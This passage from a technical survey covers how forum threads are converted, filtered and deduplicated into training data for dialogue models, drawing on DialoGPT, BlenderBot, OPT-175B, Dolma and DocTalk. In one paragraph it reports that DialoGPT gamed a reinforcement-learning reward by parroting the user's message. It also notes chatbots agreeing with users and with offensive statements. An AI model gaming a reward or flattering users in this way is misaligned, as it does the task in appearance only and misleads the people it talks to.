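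| System | Parameters | Discussion text | One training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, 2019 | Up to 762 million | 147 million Reddit conversations | A whole branch, from opening post to last reply |
| Meena, 2020 | 2.6 billion | 867 million examples from social media | One reply and up to seven earlier messages |
| BlenderBot, 2020 | Up to 9.4 billion | 1.5 billion Reddit comments | One comment and up to 128 tokens of the thread above it |
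| Flashback-GPT, 2021 | 1.4 billion | 55 million forum posts | Up to 400 tokens of posts in order, with quotations |
| LaMDA, 2022 | Up to 137 billion | 1.12 billion dialogues, plus web documents | Running text |

### What human raters found

In single replies, DialoGPT was nearly as convincing as a person. Zhang, Sun and colleagues paired its replies to 2,000 Reddit messages with real ones and asked three judges per pair which reply a person was more likely to have written. The judges chose the real reply 50% of the time and the model's 45% of the time, and were undecided the rest of the time.

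The result reversed when the researchers changed how they selected the model's replies. DialoGPT wrote 16 candidates, and a second model picked the one from which it could best predict the original message. This penalises replies such as "I don't know" that could follow almost anything. Judges then preferred the model's replies to human ones, by 50% to 46%. The researchers suggest that many of the human replies were erratic or relied on internet jokes that the judges did not know. One judge complained that the meme "I was today years old when I realized this" did not sound human.

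DialoGPT did worse in longer conversations. When Adiwardana and colleagues had people chat with the largest DialoGPT model for at least 14 turns, raters found that 57% of its replies made sense and 39% were specific to the conversation, for an average of 48%. On the same average, the basic version of Meena scored 72%, the final version 79%, and people 86%. Microsoft had not released its procedure for choosing DialoGPT's replies, so the researchers wrote their own, and a better one might have raised the model's score.

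The evaluation included specificity because a chatbot can make sense while saying very little. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for making sense, while DialoGPT scored 62% on the same prompts.

The basic version of Meena began repeating itself towards the end of about a third of its conversations. In one, it said it would love to go to Japan, then kept saying so while the user accused it of lying. The researchers had already deleted quoted copies of earlier messages from the training data, so quotation in threads is unlikely to be the main cause. They reduced the problem with a rule that rejected any reply sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. This rule accounted for most of the final version's improvement.

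DialoGPT's developers accidentally caused a different kind of repetition when they tried using reinforcement learning to reward replies from which the second model could predict the user's message. DialoGPT learned to repeat the message. A badly chosen reward can therefore teach a model to parrot the user, as forum quotation could.

### Length, fine-tuning and decoding

Ratings of different chatbots are weak evidence of the effect of their training text. Meena and BlenderBot, for example, differed in size, fine-tuning and decoding (the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into a reply) as well as in training text. Comparing versions of one chatbot is more useful. Roller and colleagues asked people to read conversations with Meena and with a version of BlenderBot, and to choose which chatbot they would rather talk to and which sounded more human. The table shows how often they chose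 BlenderBot.

| Version of BlenderBot | Would rather talk to it | Sounds more human |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned, minimum reply length | 75% | 65% |
| The same, without the minimum length | 50% | 46% |
| The same as the first, without fine-tuning | 53% | 56% |
| 9.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned, minimum length | 67% | 66% |
| 90 million parameters, fine-tuned, minimum length | 61% | 59% |

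Removing the minimum length hurt BlenderBot's results about as much as removing all of its fine-tuning, at least on the first question. The largest model did no better than the middle one on that question, and in a direct comparison, 56% preferred the smaller of the two. Even the version with 90 million parameters did better against Meena than the version 30 times its size trained only on Reddit.

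The minimum length matters because BlenderBot used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial replies and extends those with the highest probability. Beam search tends to favour short replies. Without the minimum, BlenderBot's replies averaged 9.5 tokens, compared with 18 for people chatting with one another and about 38 for the Reddit comments it was trained to predict. Setting a minimum of 20 tokens raised the average to 21, which suggests that the short replies came from the decoding method rather than from Reddit.

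Decoding can also change what a reply says, even when the model and its training data stay the same. Adiwardana and colleagues asked Meena "Why do you like the ocean?" using two decoding methods. Beam search gave ten near-identical replies, most of them variations on not liking the ocean but loving it. Random sampling gave ten different replies, including a story about moving to Hawaii to study marine biology.

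Tone is easier to connect to Reddit. Roller and colleagues had the smallest BlenderBot reply to messages from Reddit and from ConvAI2, a set of friendly chats between paid workers. A classifier then looked for unsafe language in the replies:

| Who wrote the replies | Unsafe replies on Reddit | Unsafe replies in ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| BlenderBot trained on Reddit only | 17.8% | 12.1% |
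| BlenderBot after fine-tuning | 9.5% | 1.6% |

On Reddit, the classifier flagged the model with no fine-tuning as unsafe about as often as it flagged people. In the friendly ConvAI2 chats, it flagged the model three times as often as people, which suggests that the model carried some of Reddit's tone into conversations where people behaved better. A list of bad words flagged only 0.1% of the model's ConvAI2 replies, so most of the replies the classifier flagged there used ordinary words. Some of these were probably false alarms, since the classifier makes mistakes.

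This comparison shows that a small amount of polite conversation can change a model's tone, but it does not isolate the effect of Reddit because Roller and colleagues did not pretrain a matching model on other text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues warned that DialoGPT might agree with offensive statements, and later experiments measured this habit directly.

Roller and colleagues noticed that BlenderBot tended to agree with harmless statements too. If a user said they had a dog and loved walking it, BlenderBot often replied that it did too. They saw similar behaviour in Meena's conversations. The habit could come from threads where people share similar experiences. In BlenderBot, it could also come from fine-tuning on chats where two strangers try to get along.

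### Losing track of the speaker

BlenderBot could also mistake itself for the person it was talking to. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Am I Me or You?*, using a fantasy role-playing game called LIGHT. They fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot on conversations from the game. In one exchange, it was playing a guest talking to a thief and said, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!"

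Paid workers held about 100 conversations with each version of the model and marked every reply in which it mistook its identity:

| Version | Replies with a mistake | Conversations with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 128 tokens of context | 6.5% | 35% |
| BlenderBot, 1,024 tokens of context | 7.4% | 38% |
| With repeated attention to its character and the setting | 4.0% | 24% |
| With attention to its character, and a classifier to choose replies | 2.2% | 15% |
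| People | 1.3% | 5% |

BlenderBot stayed in character no better with a context of 1,024 tokens, which always included its character description, than with one of 128 tokens, which soon dropped it. Losing the description therefore doesn't seem to explain the errors. In a sample of errors from standard beam search, 58% were cases in which the model confused its partner's character with its own.

Another possible explanation is that forum threads can have more than two speakers. In a two-person chat, whoever is about to reply also wrote the message before last, so a dog mentioned in that message is theirs. In a Reddit branch, the next writer may be someone new. Cho's comment comes two messages after Ana's, but the flat bread is Ana's. If the training data doesn't mark who wrote each message, a model may learn to treat any detail in the conversation as its own.

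In *PLATO-XL*, Bao, He and colleagues (2021) argue that models trained on social media mix up information from different people in this way. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on Reddit conversations with an added label for each speaker. Earlier messages by the author of the reply share one label, and each other person gets a different one, so the labels would distinguish Ana, Ben and Cho even if their names were missing.

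The researchers then had chatbots talk to themselves and asked raters to mark contradictions on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Their model, PLATO-XL, scored 0.024, BlenderBot scored 0.084 and DialoGPT scored 0.508. The labels may have helped, but PLATO-XL was also four times the size of the BlenderBot version tested and more than 30 times the size of the DialoGPT version, so the effect of the labels can't be separated from the effect of size using these scores.

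Other results from Shuster and colleagues suggest that unclear speakers are not the whole problem. They trained one version of BlenderBot to write replies and to identify who was speaking. It could pick the right character from 427 candidates 87% of the time, yet it mistook its own identity in 10% of its replies, a higher rate than the ordinary version's. It had the information to tell speakers apart but did not use it reliably when writing.

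The improvements in the table also came without any change to the Reddit pretraining. The threads could still have caused the problem, since a remedy can work whatever the cause. Every generative model in the study started from a BlenderBot pretrained on Reddit, so there was no model without that pretraining for comparison. Many-speaker threads are a plausible cause, and testing this would require training on the same messages with and without speaker labels. Later experiments on thread formats come closer to such a test.

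### OPT-175B

Forum threads made up less of the training data for Meta's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, than for the others. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (*OPT*, 2022) trained it on about 180 billion tokens, including news, books, Wikipedia, web pages, Hacker News and Reddit. They describe Reddit as a primary source.

They kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which reduced the Reddit text by about two thirds. In the baking example, this would keep the comments by Ana, Ben and Cho and remove Dee's, however good it was. The method favours exchanges in which people keep replying, which may include more arguments than a random sample of branches would. A question that somebody answers well the first time often produces a short chain.

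The researchers tested OPT-175B, which had not been fine-tuned on dialogue, on five sets of conversations. They gave it only the conversation so far, with the speakers marked as "Person 1" and "Person 2", and measured its perplexity on the next message. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers compared OPT-175B with two BlenderBot models, each with 2.7 billion parameters.

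| Conversations | BlenderBot, Reddit only | BlenderBot, fine-tuned | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 (getting to know a stranger) | 18.9 | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (discussing a topic) | 21.0 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 11.6 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Blended Skill Talk (a mixture of the above) | 17.4 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| Wizard of the Internet | 18.0 | 14.7 | 12.0 |

OPT-175B beat the Reddit-only model on every test and came close to the fine-tuned BlenderBot on most. It had the lowest perplexity on Wizard of the Internet, the only set BlenderBot had not trained on. The ConvAI2 score surprised the researchers, so they checked whether that test had leaked into the training data. They searched the data for the first ConvAI2 conversation and did not find it, and the model did equally well on an unpublished part of ConvAI2.

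These scores measure how well a model predicts what people say in a conversation, not how well it holds one. When given a direct instruction, OPT-175B tended to write a dialogue beginning with that instruction rather than carry it out. It also got stuck in loops. Both problems are common in base models, so they are not evidence of an effect specific to Reddit data. Neither are the good scores, because OPT-175B was about 65 times the size of the Reddit-only BlenderBot and was also trained on many other kinds of text.

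OPT-175B produced toxic language at a higher overall rate than two other large models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The researchers gave it the openings of 10,000 passages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. All three models produced more toxic language when the openings were more toxic.

OPT-175B's behavior also depended heavily on how a conversation began. On a test of unsafe replies, where lower is better, it scored 0.03 after safe messages, about the same as the fine-tuned BlenderBot, while the Reddit-only model scored 0.30. After unsafe messages, OPT-175B scored 0.57, worse than the Reddit-only model's 0.45 and the fine-tuned model's 0.25. This fits the idea that a model can learn to answer rudeness with rudeness. But the amount of Reddit text alone cannot explain the pattern, because the Reddit-only model had seen proportionally more of it and gave many more unsafe replies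 after safe messages.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues suspect that exposure to toxic language in unmoderated social media text made OPT-175B more likely to produce it. The same exposure might explain why it detected hate speech better than GPT-3. They also note that they tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, which may have added safety controls. If so, part of the gap between the two models would come from those controls rather than the training data.

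They did not test their suspicion by training a version of OPT without Reddit. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a later chatbot with versions of 30 and 175 billion parameters built on OPT, and a smaller version built on a different model. All three base models were pretrained partly on Reddit, so comparing the chatbot's versions could not show what Reddit had contributed.

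## Experiments on thread format and quoted text

DialoGPT, BlenderBot and OPT-175B were each trained on Reddit threads, converted differently for each model. The models also differed in size and training, so comparing them cannot show which conversion worked best. A cleaner test is to train the same model several times and change only the thread format. Soldaini and colleagues ran a test of this kind while building Dolma. They chose the format that kept no thread structure because it scored best on standard benchmarks, but none of those benchmarks tested conversation.

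Anyone who turns an archive into training text has to decide:

- which parts of each web page are the posts
- how many messages to put in one document, and in what order
- whether to show who wrote each message
- whether to keep, mark or delete quotations
- which messages to leave out because they are too short, too long or too unpopular

### Finding the posts on a web page

A forum page surrounds each post with a username, a date, buttons and advertisements. An extractor is a program designed to keep the main text of a page and drop the rest. One common extractor, jusText, splits the page into blocks and classifies each block by features such as its length, its proportion of link text, and how many very common words it contains. A username is short, is often a link and rarely includes a word like "the", so jusText would probably discard it. It might also discard a one-line reply.

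Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran jusText and two other extractors on the same Common Crawl pages, then applied the same filters to all three sets of text. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. About a quarter of the sites with at least 50 surviving pages got 60% or more of those pages from a single extractor. A forum could therefore be well represented in one corpus and nearly absent from another built from the same crawl with a different extractor.

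The choice of extractor made little difference on standard benchmarks. Models with 7 billion parameters averaged between 41.2 and 42.6 on a set of language tests, a gap that Li and colleagues think is probably noise. The choice mattered much more for text whose layout carries meaning. When the researchers added pages with tables to the training data, the models scored 11.9, 3.7 or 1.6 on questions about tables, depending on the extractor. The layout of a thread also carries meaning, since it shows who is speaking and which words are quoted. Conversational ability could therefore depend on the extractor too, even if general benchmark scores barely change, but the researchers tested only language understanding, tables and code.

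Another approach is to train a model to recognise the main text. *AICC* (2025) introduces a 7.3-trillion-token corpus made this way from Common Crawl. Its parser is designed to preserve document structure, including formulas, code and tables. On 7,887 annotated pages, it scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure of how many short word sequences its output shared with the correct text. This measure is not well suited to threads. If an extractor dropped every username from a page of long posts, it would lose very few word sequences, but a reader could no longer tell the speakers apart.

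Later filters can remove names that the extractor kept. For Dolma's web pages, Soldaini and colleagues used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, then applied a punctuation rule. According to the main text of their paper, the rule removes paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, but according to the datasheet, it removes documents in which more than half of the lines do not end in punctuation. Usernames, dates and button labels seldom end in a full stop, so the paragraph version would tend to strip the names from a forum page, and the document version would tend to discard pages with many short posts. Both effects are inferences, because Soldaini and colleagues did not test the rule on forums separately.

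### Dolma's comparison of three formats

Reddit's data come as individual messages with links between them, so Soldaini and colleagues did not need an extractor. They compared three formats for combining the messages. The table shows how the baking thread would look in each.

| Format | Documents it makes from the thread | What the model sees before Cho's rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Separate messages | Three, one for each message | Nothing from the thread |
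| Partial threads | Two: Ana's question, and a dialogue between Ben and Cho | Ben's jab |
| Full threads | One, with indentation to show the depth of each reply | Ana's question and Ben's jab |

Partial threads leave out the opening post, which becomes a separate document. They also have a maximum depth, so a long exchange is split into several fragments. Only the full-thread format places Ben's answer after Ana's question.

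For each format, the researchers trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. The models could process 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,800 words of Reddit text at the ratio of words to tokens reported for Dolma. A busy thread would not fit, so even the models trained on full threads would often have seen only part of a discussion.

Soldaini and colleagues report that separate messages gave the best results on their evaluation suite. They illustrate this with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. An appendix covers five more tests, on school science, physical common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. The paper plots all of these results over the course of training but does not give a figure for the size of the advantage.

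A small advantage could be due to chance. When Li and colleagues trained models of about this size three times with the same extractor, average scores on their language tests had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points. They used a different set of tests and trained on fewer tokens, so the figure is only a rough guide to the noise in the Dolma experiment.

Soldaini and colleagues suggest that threads did worse because combining messages adds artificial formatting and the combined documents may contain short and repeated comments. They did not test either explanation, and left better formats for future work. If indentation and other added marks caused the problem, a simpler layout might solve it. If short comments caused it, the experiment may have compared different content as well as different formats. Dolma's final rules remove short comments, but the paper does not make clear whether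 the researchers had removed them from all three versions before the test.

The choice of tests may also have favoured separate messages. In each test, the model ranks a few possible answers by the probability it assigns them, and never writes a reply. The passages are short and make sense on their own, much like a long Reddit comment, so learning who is answering whom does little to improve a model's score.

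The appendix also plots how well the models predicted text from 11 collections, including posts from 4chan, the social network Gab and a group of masculinist forums. These posts are closer to discussion than a science quiz is, but a model can become better at predicting forum posts without becoming better at answering a person. The experiment supports using separate messages to raise benchmark scores in small models. It does not show which format would teach a model to take turns, stay in its role or end an exchange.

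Other corpus builders have kept discussions together. When Kandpal and colleagues, including Soldaini, built the Common Pile, they put each Stack Exchange question in the same document as its answers. They expected online discussions to help models answer questions and follow the structure of a conversation.

### What Dolma's Reddit filters remove

Dolma's filters probably affect short conversational turns even more than its format does. The right-hand column of this table is inference, since Soldaini and colleagues did not measure how the filters affect conversations.

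| What Dolma leaves out | Probable effect on the conversations (inference) |
|---|---|
| Comments under 500 characters | Most thanks, brief answers, clarifying questions and goodbyes disappear |
| Opening posts under 400 characters | Short questions disappear |
| Comments with fewer than three votes | Many late replies and unpopular opinions disappear |
| Messages that their authors deleted or moderators removed | Some replies lose the message that provoked them |
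| Messages from 26,123 banned or adult communities | Whole communities disappear, along with their ways of talking |

The minimum length for opening posts is lower because the researchers thought these were of higher quality than comments, but their datasheet gives 500 characters for both.

Five hundred characters is about 100 words, or 130 tokens. That is more than three times the average length of the Reddit comments that BlenderBot was trained to predict, and about seven times the length of a typical message in the same study's chats between people. All three messages in the baking thread are far too short to be kept. The messages that were kept average about 190 words, so they resemble short essays more than turns in a chat.

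The vote rule removes a different set of comments. Soldaini and colleagues chose it partly because low scores are more common among deeply nested comments and in emotionally charged discussions. A Reddit comment starts with its author's vote, so it needs upvotes from at least two other readers to reach three. When two people are still talking at the bottom of a thread, often nobody else is reading. The rule is therefore likely to remove the later turns of a conversation, including those where someone admits a mistake or says the advice worked.

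If these inferences are right, a model trained on Dolma's Reddit text would learn to write long, well-received comments but would get little practice at brief exchanges. The effect on a finished model could still be small, because Reddit makes up only about 3% of Dolma, web pages contribute other forum text, and developers can change reply length during post-training.

Dolma's metadata record which thread each message came from, so someone could use them to regroup the surviving messages by conversation. The short replies between those messages would still be missing.

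### Order and speaker labels

Gao and colleagues faced a similar choice when they added Hacker News to the Pile. They started with each comment that directly answered the story, then moved down the tree by choosing the reply with the most replies at each step. They labelled each comment with its author's name. This method keeps a reply next to the comment it answers and avoids repeating the same opening comments for every branch. It also leaves out side branches, so if two people had answered Ben, the document would include only one of the replies.

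GitHub issues are simpler because their comments already form a single sequence. The StarCoder developers kept that sequence and replaced usernames with numbers.

| Source | What one document contains | How it identifies speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News in the Pile | A story and one chain of replies under each top-level comment | Usernames |
| GitHub issues in StarCoder | The comments on one issue, in order | Numbers |
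| Reddit in Dolma | A single message | It does not |

Numbers may be better than usernames for teaching a model to follow a conversation. A username can appear in thousands of threads, so a model may learn facts about that person, while a number only shows which messages in a thread have the same author. Neither project tested this. Each trained on one format, so the quality of its models is weak evidence about which labels work better.

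Dutta, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Can Unsupervised Knowledge Transfer from Social Discussions Help Argument Mining?*, used a more detailed format for a different purpose, which was to find claims and their supporting premises in online debates. They trained on text from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Each document was a branch of a thread, from the opening post to the last reply. A numbered marker before each post identified its writer, and other markers showed where quotations began and ended.

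The researchers trained two pretrained models further by hiding phrases such as "I think" and words such as "so" and "if" and having the models fill them in. RoBERTa processed one comment at a time, while Longformer could process up to 4,096 tokens of a thread. The researchers then fine-tuned both to find claims and premises in hand-annotated debates. The table shows their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of correct passages a model finds with the share of its selections that are correct.

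| Model | Extra training on ChangeMyView | Claims | Premises | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, one comment at a time | No | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa, one comment at a time | Yes | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Longformer, whole threads | No | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Longformer, whole threads | Yes | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The extra training helped the model given whole threads but not the one given single comments. The gap was largest for premises, which makes sense because a statement often counts as a reason only in relation to something said earlier. For example, "Cold water slows yeast down too" serves as a reason when it follows a question about bread that didn't rise, but on its own it is just a fact.

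This result is compatible with Dolma's. Dutta and colleagues tested a skill that depends on earlier messages, while most of Dolma's tests did not depend on them, so the best format may vary with the task. The experiment is limited evidence about speaker labels because the researchers did not report versions without the labels or the quotation markers, and the two models differed in design as well as in how much text they could take in. Both models were built to analyse text, so the experiment did not involve writing replies.

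### What happens when quotations disappear

A corpus builder can safely delete a quotation if the original message is already in the same document. Adiwardana and colleagues could remove quoted text from Meena's data because each training example already included earlier messages. The StarCoder developers were in a similar position with replies sent by email, because email programs often add a copy of the comment being answered, which already appears higher up in the issue.

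When each message is a separate document, a quotation may be the only remaining trace of the other person. Deleting it leaves an answer to an unknown question. The damage is worst in an interleaved reply, where the writer answers several points in turn. Suppose Ben had answered a longer message from Ana:

```
Ana wrote:
> I used cold water.
That won't help.
> Should I buy new yeast?
Yes, if the packet is out of date.
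```

Without the lines that begin with ">", the article becomes:

```
Ana wrote:
That won't help.
Yes, if the packet is out of date.
```

Ben's two answers now look like a single statement by Ana, and the question that "Yes" answered is gone. A model trained on many articles like this could learn to change the subject abruptly or to answer questions that nobody asked. No published experiment in this area has compared models trained with and without such deletions, so this remains a prediction.

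The 103-billion-token Usenet corpus may have this problem, since most replies in its preview on Hugging Face lack the quoted lines that the seller says are there. Several details suggest that a program deleted every line starting with ">":

- One post from a Linux newsgroup has the end of a web address, "race-for-her-life/", directly below the line that introduces the quotation. The beginning of the address is missing. Long quoted lines sometimes wrapped onto a second line with no ">", and a program looking for ">" would miss the second half.
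- A post from a flight-simulator group ends with an introduction to a quotation and then the single word "it.", which is probably another such remnant.
- In a post about a computer game, the writer makes one retort after another, including "No. You said you want one key per attack." The remarks that prompted them are gone.

The preview is too small to show how common the problem is. It displays only the beginnings of about 100 posts, all from the comp.* groups on computing, and some may have quotations after the cutoff. According to the seller's description, message identifiers are also scrambled and authors' email addresses are left out, but the preview has what look like original identifiers and partly scrambled addresses. The preview may therefore come from a different version of the data.

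The lines could also have disappeared before the seller obtained the posts. A buyer could investigate by searching the 65,000-post sample for replies that have an introduction but no quotation, then running the same search on part of the full corpus.

Keeping quotations also has risks. Flashback-GPT, which was trained on quoted posts, often misquoted people. Dutta and colleagues' markers at least identify the words that someone else wrote, but whether such markers would reduce misquoting is untested.

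### Rewriting documents as dialogue

Instead of repairing old threads, some researchers make new conversations from ordinary documents. Lee, Bonab and colleagues (2025), in *DocTalk*, argue that models learn mostly from continuous prose but then have to handle conversations that last many turns. They turned Wikipedia into 730,707 dialogues in three steps:

1. They selected up to three articles connected by links, such as a hospital, a medical school and the organisation that runs the hospital.
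2. They split the articles into paragraphs and shuffled these into a new order. A scoring model, trained on existing dialogues, favoured paragraphs that would make a natural next reply.
3. They had a language model write a question for each paragraph to answer. The question became the user's turn and the paragraph became the assistant's.

Wikipedia's editors wrote the assistant's words, which limits the number of invented facts. The average dialogue has 82 turns, with 27 words per question and 87 per answer. It contains no greetings or small talk.

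To test the data, Lee and colleagues continued pretraining Mistral-7B on 30 billion tokens. A quarter of the training mix differed between versions of the model, and the rest was web text and books. They then fine-tuned each version on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and tested each version on two conversational tests.

The first evaluation was CoQA, in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage. Later questions, such as "Who is she?", depend on earlier ones, and the score measures how closely the words of each answer match a reference answer. The second used 73 shopping conversations. Another language model judged whether each reply's introduction and bullet points addressed what the customer wanted.

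| What made up a quarter of the training mix | CoQA score | Words per CoQA answer | Customer wishes covered in both parts of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wikipedia articles | 0.34 | 12.6 | 25% |
| Linked articles in their original order | 0.29 | 14.0 | 27% |
| Linked articles in their original order, with questions | 0.27 | 12.1 | 25% |
| DocTalk (reordered paragraphs, with questions) | 0.38 | 9.5 | 33% |
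| The first 30 turns of each DocTalk dialogue | 0.40 | 9.1 | 19% |
| WikiDialog | 0.36 | 11.0 | 26% |

WikiDialog is an earlier dataset from the *Dialog Inpainting* project, which inserted a question between the sentences of a document.

DocTalk did better than ordinary Wikipedia on both tests, but its advantage is hard to interpret. On CoQA, both versions produced 60% of the expected words. DocTalk's answers scored higher because they contained fewer extra words, so part of the gain may come from brevity. The shopping test is small. Each conversation has one to three wishes to address, so the difference between 25% and 33% is between 6 and 17 wishes. The shortened dialogues also ranked inconsistently, first on CoQA and last on shopping.

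In the versions with linked articles, adding questions without reordering the paragraphs lowered the CoQA score slightly, from 0.29 to 0.27. The score improved only when the researchers also reordered them. Changing topic and later returning to it may have taught the model to look further back in the conversation. If so, alternating turns alone are not enough to improve a model's memory for a conversation, and the order of the turns matters too.

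Unlike the experiments on Dolma and on extractors, this one measures one conversational habit, whether a model uses what was said earlier. It does not measure tone, agreement, confusion between speakers or how a model ends an exchange. The dialogues would be a weak source for most of those habits because their two speakers never quarrel, misunderstand each other or ask for clarification. Lee and colleagues suggest adding clarifications and misconceptions in future versions. Forum threads already contain plenty of both, often in the short replies that Dolma's filters discard.

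## Duplicate text in threads and deduplication studies

Training data from old threads repeats many passages. Ana's question about flat bread appeared three times in the Usenet version of the baking thread, and replies in a long discussion can keep quoting the opening message for weeks. Most corpus builders remove duplicates before training, partly because a model trained on a passage too often may memorise it, meaning it can reproduce it word for word. Researchers designed the usual deduplication methods mainly for copied web pages, and these methods handle quoted replies poorly.

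### Sources of repetition

Threads repeat text for several reasons:

- **Quoting.** Replies copy some or all of the messages they answer. *Toward Automatic Understanding of the Function of Affective Language in Support Groups* (2016), a study of a fertility forum, describes quotations both before and after the new text, and some posts that contained only a quotation.
- **Crossposting and multiposting.** A collector may save a crosspost once for each newsgroup. Some people instead post a separate copy to each group, which is called multiposting. Each of those copies has its own identifier, so a program that compares identifiers would miss them.
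- **Signatures.** Someone who posts 2,000 articles may leave 2,000 copies of the same four lines. A heavily repeated username can even become a "glitch token", which some models handle erratically.
- **Mirrored archives.** Several websites may display the same newsgroup or mailing list. A crawler may also save one thread many times over the years, sometimes with new replies at the end.
- **Page templates.** Forum software puts the same menus and rules around every thread.
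- **Copypasta.** Reddit users paste the same joke or rant into many threads.

Readers don't need repeated menus, but they often need a quotation to understand the reply. Programs can also use quotations to reconstruct threads. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024) describes methods that do this for email by finding words that replies share with earlier messages. A good deduplication method for threads would therefore have to treat quotations differently from other copies.

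### The cost of full quoting

Suppose ten people post in turn, and each writes 100 new tokens after quoting everything before. The first message has 100 tokens, the second 200 and the tenth 1,000, so the thread has

100 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 5,500 tokens.

Suppose a thread has ten messages, each with 100 tokens of new text. If each reply quotes the whole previous message, including its quotes, the thread contains 5,500 tokens. Only 1,000 of these are new, so 82% are copies. If each reply quotes only the new text of the previous message, the first message has 100 tokens and the other nine have 200 each. The total falls to 1,900 tokens, of which 47% are copies.

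In a thread of n messages of equal length, quoted copies make up (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the text if each reply quotes every earlier message. This share grows with the thread and reaches about 90% at 20 messages. If each reply quotes only the previous message, the share is (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is always below half.

These derivations use an invented thread. They leave out the ">" marks and the lines that introduce quotations, which would add tokens, and they assume that nobody trims quotations, though many posters do.

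Full quoting also duplicates some messages more than others. In a ten-message thread, the opening message appears ten times and the last message once. If the thread begins with a question and ends with the solution, the model trains on the question ten times as often as on the solution.

### Three methods and a quoted reply

Corpus builders mostly use exact-substring matching, MinHash and paragraph matching to remove duplicate text. None of the studies discussed here tested these methods on threads, so the results below for quoted replies are derived from how each method works.

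Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, developed a method for finding exact copies of passages anywhere in a corpus:

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence of tokens.
2. List every suffix, which is the text from a given position to the end of the sequence, and sort the list alphabetically. Two copies of a passage begin with the same tokens, so they end up next to each other.
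3. Look for neighbours that share at least 50 tokens, and cut the shared passage from one of the documents.

When a reply quotes a Usenet article in full, each quoted line starts with ">". A line of 70 characters is about 20 tokens at the Pile's average, so the original and the quotation share only about 20 tokens before a mark interrupts the match, and the program keeps both. In a chain of replies, each new copy has one more mark per line than the last, so the copies do not match one another either.

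The same program does find some quotations. If two people separately quote the same article in their replies, the quotations match, marks included, and the program cuts one of them. On Reddit, a single ">" can introduce a whole paragraph, so a quoted paragraph of more than 50 tokens usually matches the original. So does an unmarked quotation of that length in a forum's quote box. But many messages are too short to be caught this way. The Reddit comments that BlenderBot was trained to predict averaged about 38 tokens, so someone could quote a typical one in full without reaching the threshold.

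MinHash looks for whole documents that are nearly the same:

1. Break each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, five words. "My bread comes out flat" is one shingle, and "bread comes out flat is" is the next.
2. Use a hash function to turn each shingle into a number, and record the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either.
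3. Repeat this with many hash functions, and divide the results into groups. Two documents are a possible match if they agree on every number in at least one group.
4. Put matching documents into clusters and keep one document from each.

If there are r groups of b numbers and two documents have similarity s, the chance that they are flagged as a possible match is 1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

A 100-word message has 96 five-word shingles. A reply that quotes it and adds 100 new words has 196, including those 96. The similarity of the two messages is 96/196, or about 0.49, even if the program ignores every quotation mark. This is well below the usual deduplication thresholds. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, aimed to catch documents that were at least 75% similar. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) used a threshold of 0.8 and 13-word shingles, which would lower the similarity of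 these two messages to 0.47.

If the program counts each ">" as a word, the similarity drops further. If the quotation spans nine lines, the marks break 32 of the 96 shared shingles, and the similarity falls to about 0.27.

Full quoting causes the opposite problem later in a thread, when most of each message is old text. The table shows the settings from two studies applied to the ten-message thread, assuming 100 new words per message and ignoring the marks.

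| Pair of messages | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a possible match, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (450 groups of 20) | Chance of a match, Penedo and colleagues (14 groups of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.49 | 0.03% | 4.5% |
| Fourth and fifth | 0.80 | 99% | 92% |
| Ninth and tenth | 0.90 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues then check possible matches by counting how many edits would turn one document into the other. Penedo and colleagues keep one document from each cluster at random. If the last seven messages of the ten-message thread form a cluster, keeping the tenth loses nothing, because it quotes all the others, but keeping the fourth loses six people's contributions. On average, a random choice loses three of the ten contributions. This matters for mailing-list archives that give each message its own web page.

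Paragraph matching checks smaller pieces of text. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact record of what a program has already seen:

1. Split each document at the line breaks.
2. Use hash functions to assign each piece to several positions in a long row of bits, which all start at 0.
3. If every one of those bits is already 1, delete the piece as a copy. Otherwise, keep it and set the bits to 1.

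The filter never misses an exact copy, though it occasionally deletes something new. With ordinary line breaks, it keeps a Usenet quotation because "> My bread comes out flat" differs from "My bread comes out flat". An unmarked quotation matches the original, and the filter deletes whichever copy it processes second. On a single forum page, this is normally the quotation, and deleting it does little harm. If the messages are on different pages, the filter might process Ben's reply first and delete Ana's question from her own post.

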